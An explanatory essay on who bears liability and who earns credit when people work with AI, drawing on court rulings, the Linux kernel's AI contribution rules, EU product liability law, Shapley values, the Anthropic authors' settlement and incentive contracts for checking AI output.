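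In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Christopher Rivers held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. By his summary, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one page of a website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

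Deloitte Australia settled a similar problem without going to court. An Australian government department had paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise people on unemployment benefits. In 2025 Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither the firm nor the department had caught the errors. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. The refund was small for a firm of Deloitte's size, though the publicity probably hurt it more.

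### Human sign-off in the Linux kernel

Volunteers and company engineers write the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. Since 2004, each contributor has added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to every patch (a proposed change to the code). The line certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but not that the code works.

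The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the code the AI wrote and take "full responsibility for the contribution". According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of the project's maintainers, the people who decide which patches to accept. Sasha Levin, who wrote it up, did not promise to enforce it.

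Contributors must also disclose their use of AI in a separate "Assisted-by" line. In July 2026, Brauner proposed in *coding-assistants* (2026) that the line should just read "LLM", arguing that naming the model gives its maker free advertising and gives readers almost no useful information. According to a message sent with the proposal, at least one maintainer deletes these lines before accepting patches. Maintainers can do without this information because they already know from the sign-off whom to contact when a patch breaks something.

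The kernel's instructions go further for bug reports. An AI assistant that finds a bug should try to build a test that triggers it, then write and test a fix, and state what it could not test. It must never send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers are wasting too much time on unverified reports. A contributor can run a test in minutes, but a maintainer who gets hundreds of reports cannot run all of them.

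### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi turned this kind of reasoning into a general test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Where it isn't obvious who should pay for a harm, he proposed that the law should put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to prevent the next one, if prevention costs less than the harm. The test builds on a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under Hand's formula, people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Calabresi's test compares the parties instead of assessing each one separately.

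Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 100 of the model's market reports contains a serious error, which costs the client $20,000. The expected loss is $200 per report. Ana can check a report in an hour, which costs $100, and catches 90% of the errors. The developer can build a tool that compares every figure with published statistics and catches 60%. The tool costs $5 million a year, or $5 for each of the million such reports that customers generate annually. The table shows the cost of checking plus the remaining losses. The last column shows the same total for a client who would lose $200,000.

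| Who checks | Cost of checking | Errors that remain | Total per report, $20,000 error | Total per report, $200,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 100% | $200 | $2,000 |
| Ana | $100 | 10% | $120 | $300 |
| Developer | $5 | 40% | $85 | $805 |
| Both | $105 | 4% | $113 | $185 |

For the ordinary report, it is cheapest for only the developer to check, even though Ana would catch more errors. Once the developer's tool is in place, an hour of her checking costs $100 and prevents only $72 of losses. For the client with $200,000 at stake, both should check. If customers generated only 100,000 reports a year, the developer's tool would cost $50 per report, and Ana's checking would be cheaper for the ordinary report.

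The developer can spread the cost of one fix over every user but doesn't know what each user will do with the answer, whereas Ana knows that this client is about to build a factory. A sensible rule would therefore make developers liable for errors they could cheaply remove for everyone, and users liable for failing to check when the stakes are unusually high. The table probably overstates the benefit of combining the two, because errors that get past the tool are likely to be harder to catch, and Ana would catch fewer than 90% of them.

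In practice, contracts often decide who answers for errors. In their standard terms, AI companies commonly limit what they will pay and tell users to check the output. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the cheapest arrangement no matter whom the law held liable. Ana can't negotiate with an AI company as a bank perhaps can, so her firm may bear losses that the developer could have prevented for $5.

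### The European Union's new liability rules

For some kinds of harm, such terms no longer decide who is liable in the EU. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under both directives, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the old directive covered software. The new one defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet.

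Developers remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if they still control the product, for example through updates. This includes defects caused by a failure to provide a security update. Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. If a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the developer proves otherwise. A company that supplies an AI model for someone else's product can be liable alongside the maker. Developers can't exclude their liability by contract. Free and open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

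These rules deal with much of Matthias's problem, because a victim no longer needs to find someone at fault. But they keep an old defence, which individual countries may remove. A developer does not have to pay if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Where that defence succeeds, the victim bears the loss.

The directive does not help Ana's client. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data that they did not use for work. A company that lost money because of a wrong figure must still rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law. It is also unclear how the directive treats bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.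 A reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a chatbot's medical advice resembles the column. A claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice. No court has yet decided this question under the new rules.

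### When nobody can check it all

Relying on a person's signature always means assuming that they had time to check the work. Suppose Ana's employer has the model write 400 reports a week and asks her to sign them all. In a 40-hour week, she can check 40 of them at an hour each. If she divides the week among all 400, she has six minutes for each, which is enough to see that a report is readable but not to trace its figures.

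Checking a random sample of 40 reports a week would let most serious errors through. If one report in 100 has a serious error, the sample will contain no errors about two thirds of the time. After ten weeks, Ana would almost certainly have found some errors and could estimate the error rate, which is useful to her employer, but roughly four faulty reports would still have left the office every week.

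Workers also check less than they could. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that checking can use up the hours that AI saved. It cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that they skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Nobody had told them that skipping a check was safe, but they had no reason to expect consequences. Court fines create consequences, but only for errors that somebody notices.

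Easier checks would help more. The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation where Hicks works, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. A program can detect an invented case in seconds. It is much harder to detect an argument that cites real cases but subtly harms the client, a mistake Hicks says AI makes. The Fifth Circuit judges observed that false quotations from real cases were replacing invented cases. If so, Charlotin's figures may have fallen partly because errors have become harder to find. A second AI model can review any amount of the first one's work, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

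An employer could also produce only as many reports as people can check, or keep careful checking for clients with a lot to lose and tell the rest that nobody has verified their reports. Either way, it would give up some of what it gained from AI. If it does neither and still requires Ana to sign all 400, she becomes the crumple zone. The manager who chose that number knew that most of the reports would go out unchecked, and had more control over the errors than she did.

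## How much each contributor added

Anyone who wants to pay or praise people for their contribution instead of their effort has to measure the contribution. Ben's is easy to measure because he worked alone. Ana worked with a model, and economists have two standard ways to work out how much she and the model each added.

### Marginal product and the Shapley value

Suppose Ana, working alone for four hours, would write a report worth 40 to the client. The AI alone, with someone pasting in the client's question and forwarding the answer, would produce one worth 50. Together, Ana and the AI produce one worth 100.

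A contributor's marginal product is the output lost if that contributor left and the others stayed. Without Ana the report would be worth 50, so her marginal product is 50. Without the AI it would be worth 40, so the AI's marginal product is 60. These add up to 110, so a client who paid both amounts would pay more than the report's value of 100. The extra 10 is the value that exists only because Ana and the AI worked together, which the calculation counts once for each of them.

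The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved this problem in 1953. His method lets the contributors join one at a time, notes what each adds on joining, and averages the result over every possible order. If Ana joins first she adds 40, and if she joins second she adds 50, so her Shapley value is 45. The AI adds 50 or 60, so its value is 55. The two now add up to 100. For *n* contributors the formula is

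φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S is a group that might already be at work when contributor *i* arrives, v(S) is what that group would produce, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes first.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, two contributors who would add the same to any group get the same share, someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and the credit for two jobs together equals the sum of the credit for each. *Compositional RL* (2026) uses the rule to rate AI models by how much they add to teams of other models. The rule suits AI models because researchers can run them in every combination, whereas no firm could try all 1,024 possible groups of ten people.

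Now suppose the AI improves until it can produce a report worth 90 on its own, while the joint report is still worth 100.

| | AI alone worth 50 | AI alone worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 40 | 40 |
| Ana and the AI together | 100 | 100 |
| Ana's marginal product | 50 | 10 |
| AI's marginal product | 60 | 60 |
| Sum of marginal products | 110 | 70 |
| Ana's Shapley value | 45 | 25 |
| AI's Shapley value | 55 | 75 |

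Ana does the same work in the same four hours, and the client gets an equally good report. Her figures fall because the AI can now do most of what she does. The marginal products also add up to 30 less than the total, so paying each contributor its marginal product would leave that 30 unassigned.

An employer deciding whether to keep Ana on this job should look at her marginal product, since in the second case she is worth no more than 10. The Shapley value is instead a way to divide what the two contributors have already made. Ana might reasonably object to it too, because half of it depends on the report she would have written alone, which nobody asked for and she never wrote.

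Her contribution can grow even when the AI improves. If the improved model also raised the joint report to 150, her marginal product would be 60, higher than when she started. Her marginal product falls only if the AI's solo work improves by more than the joint result does.

### The choice of baseline

The meaning of "alone" depends on several decisions. Ana without AI might still have a search engine. The AI without Ana still needs someone to type the question, and an expert would get better results from it than a receptionist would.

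Her employer would also replace her if she left. If another analyst using the same model would write a report worth 95, Ana adds only 5 compared with her replacement. Baseball statisticians make the same comparison with "wins above replacement", which measures a player against the sort of player a team could pick up cheaply. This baseline is sensible for hiring but poor for praise, because by that measure a surgeon who saves a patient has added nothing if an equally good surgeon was on call.

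Sometimes nobody can observe the separate contributions. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. The total weight loaded doesn't reveal how much either man did. They argued that firms respond by having someone watch the workers and pay them roughly according to effort. A later reply, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, distinguishes cases where marginal products are hard to find out in practice from cases where finding them out is impossible because working together creates something extra. Ana's case has the second problem. We knew every number exactly, but her marginal product and the AI's still didn't add up to the total.

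Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether credit for a result should go only to those whose work the author used, or also to those who offered another way to reach it. For example, Leonhard Euler found the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … in 1735 with the help of Newton's identities, and a later proof uses Pythagoras's theorem instead.

Doron-Arad and Mossel show that fair rules for sharing credit can encourage worse work. Suppose Ana can write a section herself, worth 1, or reuse a colleague's section worth 100, to which she would add nothing. They prove that any rule that shares out the full value, gives nothing to people who add nothing, and gives no extra credit for overlapping contributions must base credit only on the version Ana actually produces. She therefore gets 1 for writing the worse section and 0 for reusing the better one, which encourages her to write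 the worse one. The Shapley value has this defect. A firm that paid Ana by her share of each report would similarly encourage her to throw away the model's best paragraphs.

Dropping the condition about overlap fixes the incentive. One rule that then works is to divide the value equally among everyone who could have mattered to any version. Ana would get 50 for reusing the good section and 0.5 for writing the bad one. But she would get the 50 without adding anything, and if she wrote the bad section, her colleague would share the credit for work he had no part in.

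### Why pay follows scarcity

The value a tool adds has little to do with the price of renting it. Suppose Ana pays the equivalent of 1 per report to use the model. In the first case the model adds 60, but its developer receives only 1, because other developers sell similar models and a developer that charged 50 would lose its customers. The other 59 goes to Ana, her employer or the client.

How Ana and the client divide the value she adds depends mainly on how many people could do her job. If she is the only analyst who can turn a report worth 50 into one worth 100, the client would pay her up to about 50. If a thousand analysts can do it and each would accept 8 for four hours' work, competition will push her fee down to about 8, even though she adds just as much.

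Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that water is far more useful than diamonds but far cheaper. Economists in the 1870s explained that a price reflects the value of one more unit, not of the whole supply, and one more bucket of water is worth little where water is plentiful. Similarly, wages in a competitive market tend towards the value of what one more worker would add. The American economist John Bates Clark argued in 1899 that each worker therefore gets what he creates. But the value one more worker adds falls as more people compete to do the same job, even if everyone already there works as before. So Clark's conclusion holds for the last worker a firm hires, but wages are a poor measure of what a whole profession contributes.

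The same reasoning applies to the model, which is cheap because several good ones exist. A developer with no rivals could charge Ana much more without contributing any more to her report.

### Measuring shares from records

A manager who wants a number for Ana's contribution probably won't calculate Shapley values. A simpler method is to compare the AI's draft with the final text. Edit distance, the standard measure, counts the characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

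In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to write audio descriptions, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. The beginners worked from a good AI draft, a poor one or nothing. The researchers built an index to measure the AI's share of the credit, combining edit distance with changes in meaning, style, timing and playback. The AI's share was 93% when the draft was good and 67% when it was poor.

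People therefore seemed to contribute almost five times as much when the AI did badly. They worked longer, about 31 minutes against 14, but much of the extra work was clearing up. Editors made 664 deletions in the poor drafts, and 83% of those removed clips that repeated a nearby description. A good draft of an origami video gave a turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90. Only one of 13 editors corrected this, although the correction takes two characters and someone folding along would be lost without it.

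An editor who verifies every line of a correct draft scores zero on this index, the same as one who never opened the draft. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their index can overrate repetitive edits and underrate careful ones. To support its validity, they cite its correlation of 0.71 with the time editors spent. This is good evidence that the index measures editing work, but it also means the index tracks hours, which it was meant to replace as a measure of contribution.

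*NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, offers two simpler ratios. The first is the student's share of the words in the final essay. The second is the student's share of all additions and deletions, where deleting ChatGPT's text counts as the student's work. The paper describes the second as an approximation of "observable editing effort", not thought.

Another approach measures how much the user's prompt helps a language model predict the final text. If the text carries 100 units of surprise without the prompt and 40 with it, the user gets 60% of the credit. Xie and colleagues proposed this score and found that it agreed with 96% of people's judgments about which of two texts owed more to a person. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, inflated the score by asking the AI to copy eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, into a news article.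 The prompt made these otherwise unguessable codes easy to predict, so the user got almost full credit for them. An article made from a title and eight codes scored higher than one made from the article's key ideas. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the scoring program had the whole prompt and 15% when the codes were removed from it.

A better formula can't fully solve the problem, because an AI model may have written the user's prompt. Suppose the same record could result from either of two cases. In one, the user worked out the argument and contributed 80%. In the other, she pasted in a prompt that another model had written and contributed nothing. Amin and colleagues point out that any score based only on that record must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of the cases.

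*Humanly* (2026) proposes collecting evidence of how a text was written. Its writing platform logs a person's activity and use of the built-in AI, then seals the log in a certificate. A determined writer could still retype an AI's answer from a phone.

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 conversations between people and AI systems. Their software breaks each goal into small requirements, such as including a rest stop after lunch, and traces who proposed or prompted each one. People did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, and the AI did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. Ana could use these figures to claim most of a report or almost none of it, depending on how much weight she gives to each kind of work.

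The software is more useful for helping people understand how they worked with an AI than for setting fees. Nine of ten people who used it to review their own conversations learned something about the collaboration that they had missed, often how many small decisions the AI had made. But in simulated tasks, the number of requirements in a session had practically no correlation with the quality of the result, so a contributor's share of the requirements doesn't measure their share of the value. Kim and colleagues also showed two teaching assistants the same analysis of a student's conversations with an AI, and one gave the student 0 while the other left the mark at 100.

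That disagreement supports Ye's argument that a trace can serve as evidence in a decision about credit but can't settle it. Ye adds that workers will avoid tools that keep logs if employers treat the logs as proof that the workers did less real work.

None of these records shows what the report would have been worth without Ana. An employer could estimate that more directly by having the model write a sample of reports without her and asking reviewers to grade both versions without knowing which is which. The model's version costs almost nothing, so this test is much cheaper than asking one man to load a truck alone. The employer would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and would still be choosing the baseline against which to measure Ana's contribution.

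### The people behind the model

A model can't use its share of the credit, so if the AI's Shapley value is 55, someone has to decide how much of that should go to the developer and how much to the people whose writing trained the model.

Suppose the developer could have built nothing without the writers' texts, and the texts would have been no use for this report without the model. The Shapley values are then about 43 for Ana and 28 each for the developer and the writers. Ana's share has dropped from 45 only because we counted the AI as two contributors instead of one. The marginal products are now 50, 60 and 60, which add up to 170 for a report worth 100. That total would grow further if we added the chipmaker and the power station, since the model would be useless without either.

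Removing one novel from the millions of texts used to train a model would hardly change the model, so the novel's marginal product is close to zero. A developer could truthfully tell each author that their book made almost no difference, even though removing all the books might ruin the model.

How much worse a model would be without the texts its developer used without permission depends on what text would replace them. In 2025 a group that included the non-profit EleutherAI collected about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two small models the group trained on this collection performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. This suggests that, for small models, the texts developers use without permission add less than their volume implies. Larger models need more text, so the result may not hold for them.

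Data-attribution methods try to trace a model's output back to particular training texts. The most direct method is to retrain the model without a text and compare the results, but this takes far too much computation to do for every book. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the effect of removing a text without retraining. The method calculates which parameter changes would make a given output more likely and which would make the model fit the training text better. It then measures how similar the two sets of changes are, correcting for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used a version of this on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed calculating Shapley values for training data in 2019, but an exact calculation would require training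 a model on every possible subset of the data.

These methods can help researchers find out why a model gave a strange answer, but they have serious weaknesses as a basis for paying people. The estimates are approximate, and for large neural networks they often differ from what retraining would show. When a hundred sources report the same fact, each one gets little credit for it. The scores also measure how much a text changed the odds of certain words, not how much those words are worth to Ana's client. Only the developer has the full training data, so authors would have to trust its figures.

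### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

The largest payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit that the writer Andrea Bartz and others brought against Anthropic, and it did not depend on any such measurement. In June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup ruled that using the books to train Claude was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, according to his summary of the ruling, reproduced by the copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not. Alsup added that buying a copy later would not absolve the company of the theft, according to Fortune (2025).

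Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, covers 482,460 books that the company had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book regardless of sales, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a copyright registration made in time.

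The money therefore pays for past copying. Anthropic told the court that neither pirated collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is right, the payment can't be a share of what the books contributed to Claude. The owners also kept their right to sue over Claude's outputs and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Some authors had asked for a licensing scheme, or for Claude to name its sources, and the judge held that these requests went beyond the settlement.

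Authors and publishers split each payment from the Anthropic copyright settlement equally by default if their contract is still in force. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the equal split as somewhat arbitrary and borrowed from a common clause in publishing contracts. It puts the payment at about $3,127 for each claimed book after costs, and calculates that one publisher, Bloomsbury, could receive $21 million. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), Charles Graeber, one of the three lead plaintiffs, called the total "a meaningful number" but hesitated to call it a complete win. The official settlement website listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, about 70% of each award.

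The judge did use effort to set one payment, the fee for the authors' lawyers. They had asked for $187.5 million, or 12.5% of the fund. She thought this would be a windfall given the hours they had worked, so she started from about 34,400 past and projected hours at their normal rates, which came to $27 million. She then multiplied that by 3.75, partly because courts also consider the quality of the work and the benefit to the clients, and awarded about $101.6 million.

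### A collective licence

If one book's contribution is too small to measure but all the books together matter a great deal, authors have a reason to bargain as a group. Radio stations already pay for music this way. A station buys one licence for a collecting society's whole catalogue, and the society divides the money among songwriters, largely by how often stations play their songs.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, proposed a licence of this kind for generative AI in 2024. A developer whose model produces music would pay 30% of its net income from the model. Songwriters would also receive a share when people used the generated music, for example on streaming services or as background music in shops. The 30% payment treats the catalogue as one contributor, so nobody has to work out what a single song added. The rate is a bargaining position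 and is not based on a measurement of the catalogue's marginal product.

Dividing the money is harder than for radio, because a model has no playlist. The society could pay the same for every work, as the Anthropic settlement does, but that would reward anyone who registered thousands of AI-generated songs. It could follow existing royalties, which would favour musicians who are already popular. It could use data attribution on a sample of outputs, which has all the weaknesses described above. Existing royalties are probably the least bad choice because they reflect what listeners wanted, though they are a poor guide to which songs the model learned from.

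The payments could also disappoint people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer of a text model earns $10 billion a year and pays 5% of it to the owners of ten million books and articles. The owners would get $50 a year for each work. That may be a fair price for a very small contribution, but it wouldn't replace a writer's lost income.

Developers also need a reason to sign a licence. In the United States, a company that buys its books and relies on Alsup's reasoning may see no need for one, although his ruling doesn't bind other courts. In the European Union, copyright owners can generally forbid commercial text and data mining of their works, so a society there can sell permission for it.

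## Pay and incentives when effort cannot be seen

Even if a client knew exactly how much Ana had added to her report, the client would still not know how to pay her for the next one. Paying people for what they did is different from giving them a reason to do it. Suppose a man offers $100 for the return of his lost dog. A neighbour who brings the dog home without knowing about the offer may deserve the money, but the offer had no effect on her. The offer did lead a boy to search for three days, but he gets no money because he didn't find the dog.

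Economists who study incentives mainly ask what a client should promise in advance when a worker would rather do less and the client can't see how much she does. This situation fits Ana, who works unseen, better than it fits Ben.

### The contract for hidden effort

The standard answer comes from a 1987 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the Nobel prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, gives the derivation. It starts with output that depends on effort and luck:

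output = a × e + noise

Here e is Ana's effort and a is the amount each unit of effort adds. The noise averages zero, has variance σ², and covers everything outside her control, such as the quality of the model's first draft. The client sees the output but not the effort, so he offers her a fixed sum plus a share s of what the output is worth.

Effort costs Ana (c/2)e², so each extra hour is harder than the last. She also dislikes unpredictable pay. In the theory, this risk costs her (r/2)s²σ², where r is her aversion to risk and s is her share, so doubling her share quadruples that cost.

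Ana chooses her effort after seeing the offer. A little more effort earns her s × a per unit and costs her c × e per unit, so she works until the two are equal, at e = sa/c. A bigger share makes her work harder.

The client has to choose the share. He must pay Ana enough to make up for her effort and her risk, and he can do that by adjusting the fixed sum, so he does best with the share that leaves the most value after both costs. Raising the share slightly brings extra effort worth a²(1 − s)/c. That gain shrinks as s approaches 1, because Ana is then already weighing nearly the full value of her work. The same small rise costs rsσ² in extra risk. At the best share, the gain and the cost are equal:

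s = a² / (a² + rcσ²)

AI can raise or lower a. An hour of Ana's work changes the result less if the model gets most of the report right whatever she does, and more if it applies each of her decisions to ten times as much material. The table sets c and rσ² to 1.

| Effect of effort (a) | Best share to pay | Ana's effort at that share | Best effort if the client could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
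| 0.5, AI halves it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2, AI doubles it | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |

When AI halves the effect of Ana's effort, her effort falls to a fifth of what it was, because each hour achieves less and the client also has less reason to tie her pay to results. If he could see her working, the best level of effort would fall only by half.

AI probably changes the other quantities too. The best share rises if AI makes work less tiring, which lowers c, and falls if the quality of its drafts varies unpredictably, which raises σ². The formula is hard to test because cautious people tend to choose safer jobs, and the Academy describes the evidence on risk and incentives as mixed. The evidence that people respond to pay for results is better. When an American car-glass company switched from fixed pay to pay per piece, output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the incentive,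 and the rest from more productive workers choosing to work there.

A share of 0.2 does not mean that Ana contributed a fifth of the report. The fixed sum can be large, so she might earn more with a share of 0.2 than with 0.8. The theory also separates pay from what people deserve in a way that Holmström (2016), in his prize lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, called "quite surprising". The client knows what effort his offer will produce, so he learns nothing about her effort from a poor report. Ana still gets less money, as though the report were evidence that she had been lazy. She has only been unlucky, and if effort is what makes people deserve pay, she doesn't deserve the cut. But if she expected the client to forgive every poor report, she would have had less reason to work.

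### What logs can add

In 1979 Holmström proved that a client should base pay on an extra piece of evidence only if it shows something about the worker's actions that the result of the work does not already show. This is now called the informativeness principle. His example is burglary insurance. If good locks make a break-in less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss is no evidence about the locks. The insurer should therefore make the customer pay a fixed amount of any loss, as a reason to lock up, and cover the rest.

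The principle gives firms a reason to log how people work with AI, since the finished report now shows less about Ana's effort. Even a poor record can help, though the client should give it less weight. A log of the model's work may be the most useful. If the client knows that the first draft was unusually bad, he can allow for that when he judges the report, as he would allow for a recession when judging a salesperson. Comparing Ana with colleagues who used the same model in the same week helps for the same reason.

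*Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes a contract that ties pay to AI-generated estimates of a worker's effort and ability. The paper concludes that these estimates bring the contract closer to the ideal one, but it assumes that the worker can't manipulate them. Ana easily could. If her pay depended on time in the chat window, she could leave it open over lunch or ask the model pointless questions, and the log would no longer be reliable evidence of her effort.

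The principle also holds only for a worker with one task, and Ana has at least two. Her prompting leaves a long record but her checking leaves almost none, so a bonus for logged activity would draw her time away from checking. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an important task is hard to measure, a firm may do best to pay no bonus even for tasks it can measure perfectly. In an experiment in Chinese factories, output rose and quality fell after managers introduced pay per piece. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to sell more products opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Holmström reports that these accounts brought in only $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far greater damage to its reputation.

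A firm that can't measure checking should therefore be cautious about paying for logged activity. It can still keep the logs to find out how a particular error got through.

### When the AI is nearly always right

A firm could instead pay Ana for accuracy, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose, as before, that one report in 100 contains a serious error, and that an hour of checking costs Ana $100 and catches 90% of these errors. Checking then raises the chance of a correct report from 99% to 99.9%, so a bonus for each correct report must be about $11,100 to make the hour worthwhile for her. If the model improves to one error in 1,000 reports, the bonus must be about $111,000, and Ana would collect it 99.9% of the time without checking anything.

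Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any bonus scheme based only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people working carefully grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Random spot checks do not help, because nearly all the reports checked will be correct.

Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer puts a mistake into one draft in ten and pays Ana for each one she catches, an hour of checking raises her chance of a bonus by nine percentage points, so a bonus of about $1,100 is enough. The bonuses cost the employer about $100 per report on average, however good the AI becomes. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch.

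The employer has to know the right answer and remove any planted error that Ana misses. Ana also mustn't be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made before.

The result also assumes that pay can't fall below zero. If Ana had to pay $11,100 for each faulty report, she would check them all. At 99.9% accuracy, she would pay only about $11 per report on average. Fines on lawyers for invented citations work a little like this. But few employees could afford such a penalty, and many would refuse a job that carried it.

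Yin and colleagues built on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem a "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may rationally choose a less reliable AI to keep people attentive, or stop having people check the work and accept occasional failures. Bastani and Cachon prefer AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, so that people know which tasks to check. There is some evidence that people pay less attention when the AI is better. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs, and those given a better AI judged applicants less accurately than those given a worse one.

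AI can also lead firms to stop asking for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose a careful report is always good and worth 120 to the firm, while a quick one is good half the time and otherwise worthless. Careful work costs Ana 40 in effort and quick work costs her 10. The firm sees only whether the report is good, so to get careful work it has to pay 60 for a good report and nothing for a bad one. Ana then gains 20 on average either way, so she is just willing to be careful, and the firm keeps 60.

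Suppose AI now cuts Ana's cost of careful work to 38 and of quick work to 2. The firm would have to pay her 72 to get careful work, which would leave it 48. If Ana has no better job to go to, the firm instead pays her a flat 2 for quick work, which is worth 60 on average, and keeps 58. Ana loses her gain of 20, and the firm earns 2 less than before AI. The firm can't prevent this by banning AI, because employees can use chatbots unnoticed.

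This depends on which kind of work AI helps more. If AI made careful checking much easier, the gap between careful and quick work would shrink and careful work would cost less to encourage. It also depends on Ana's alternatives. Fahn and colleagues find that firms keep offering the better job when workers have good enough options elsewhere, so higher unemployment benefits could make the arrangement more productive.

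Colliard and Zhao (2025) find that better AI can raise workers' pay above the minimum they would accept for the job, because shirking succeeds more often and firms must pay more to prevent it. That resembles the rise from 60 to 72, and it benefits Ana only if the firm still wants careful work. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) studies teams instead of single workers, and in its theory access to AI can lead team members to make no effort at all, even when the AI is hardly any use.

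### Effort as a signal

In Michael Spence's theory, effort can be evidence of ability even if it is useless in itself. Suppose a careful job application costs an able programmer $20 of time and a weak one $80, and employers pay $60 more to people who send one. The able programmer would gain $40 and the weak one would lose $20, so only the able one applies this way, and employers can tell them apart. If AI lets either of them write the application for $1, both will, and employers will learn nothing from it.

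Galdin and Silbert tested this on about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They measured effort as the time between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. A language model scored how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18, by answering nine questions, such as whether the writer had understood the task. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal got no credit for tailoring if it nearly copied another by the same person.

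Before ChatGPT, the same person wrote better-tailored proposals when they took longer, so the link between time and tailoring was not only due to good writers being more patient. A proposal that scored three points higher had a 30–40% better chance of success among the applications the employer considered. After the site introduced its own AI tool, this advantage fell to about 10%. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT.

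Time spent on an application still predicted almost as well as before whether the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating, but employers could no longer tell from the text how much time an applicant had spent.

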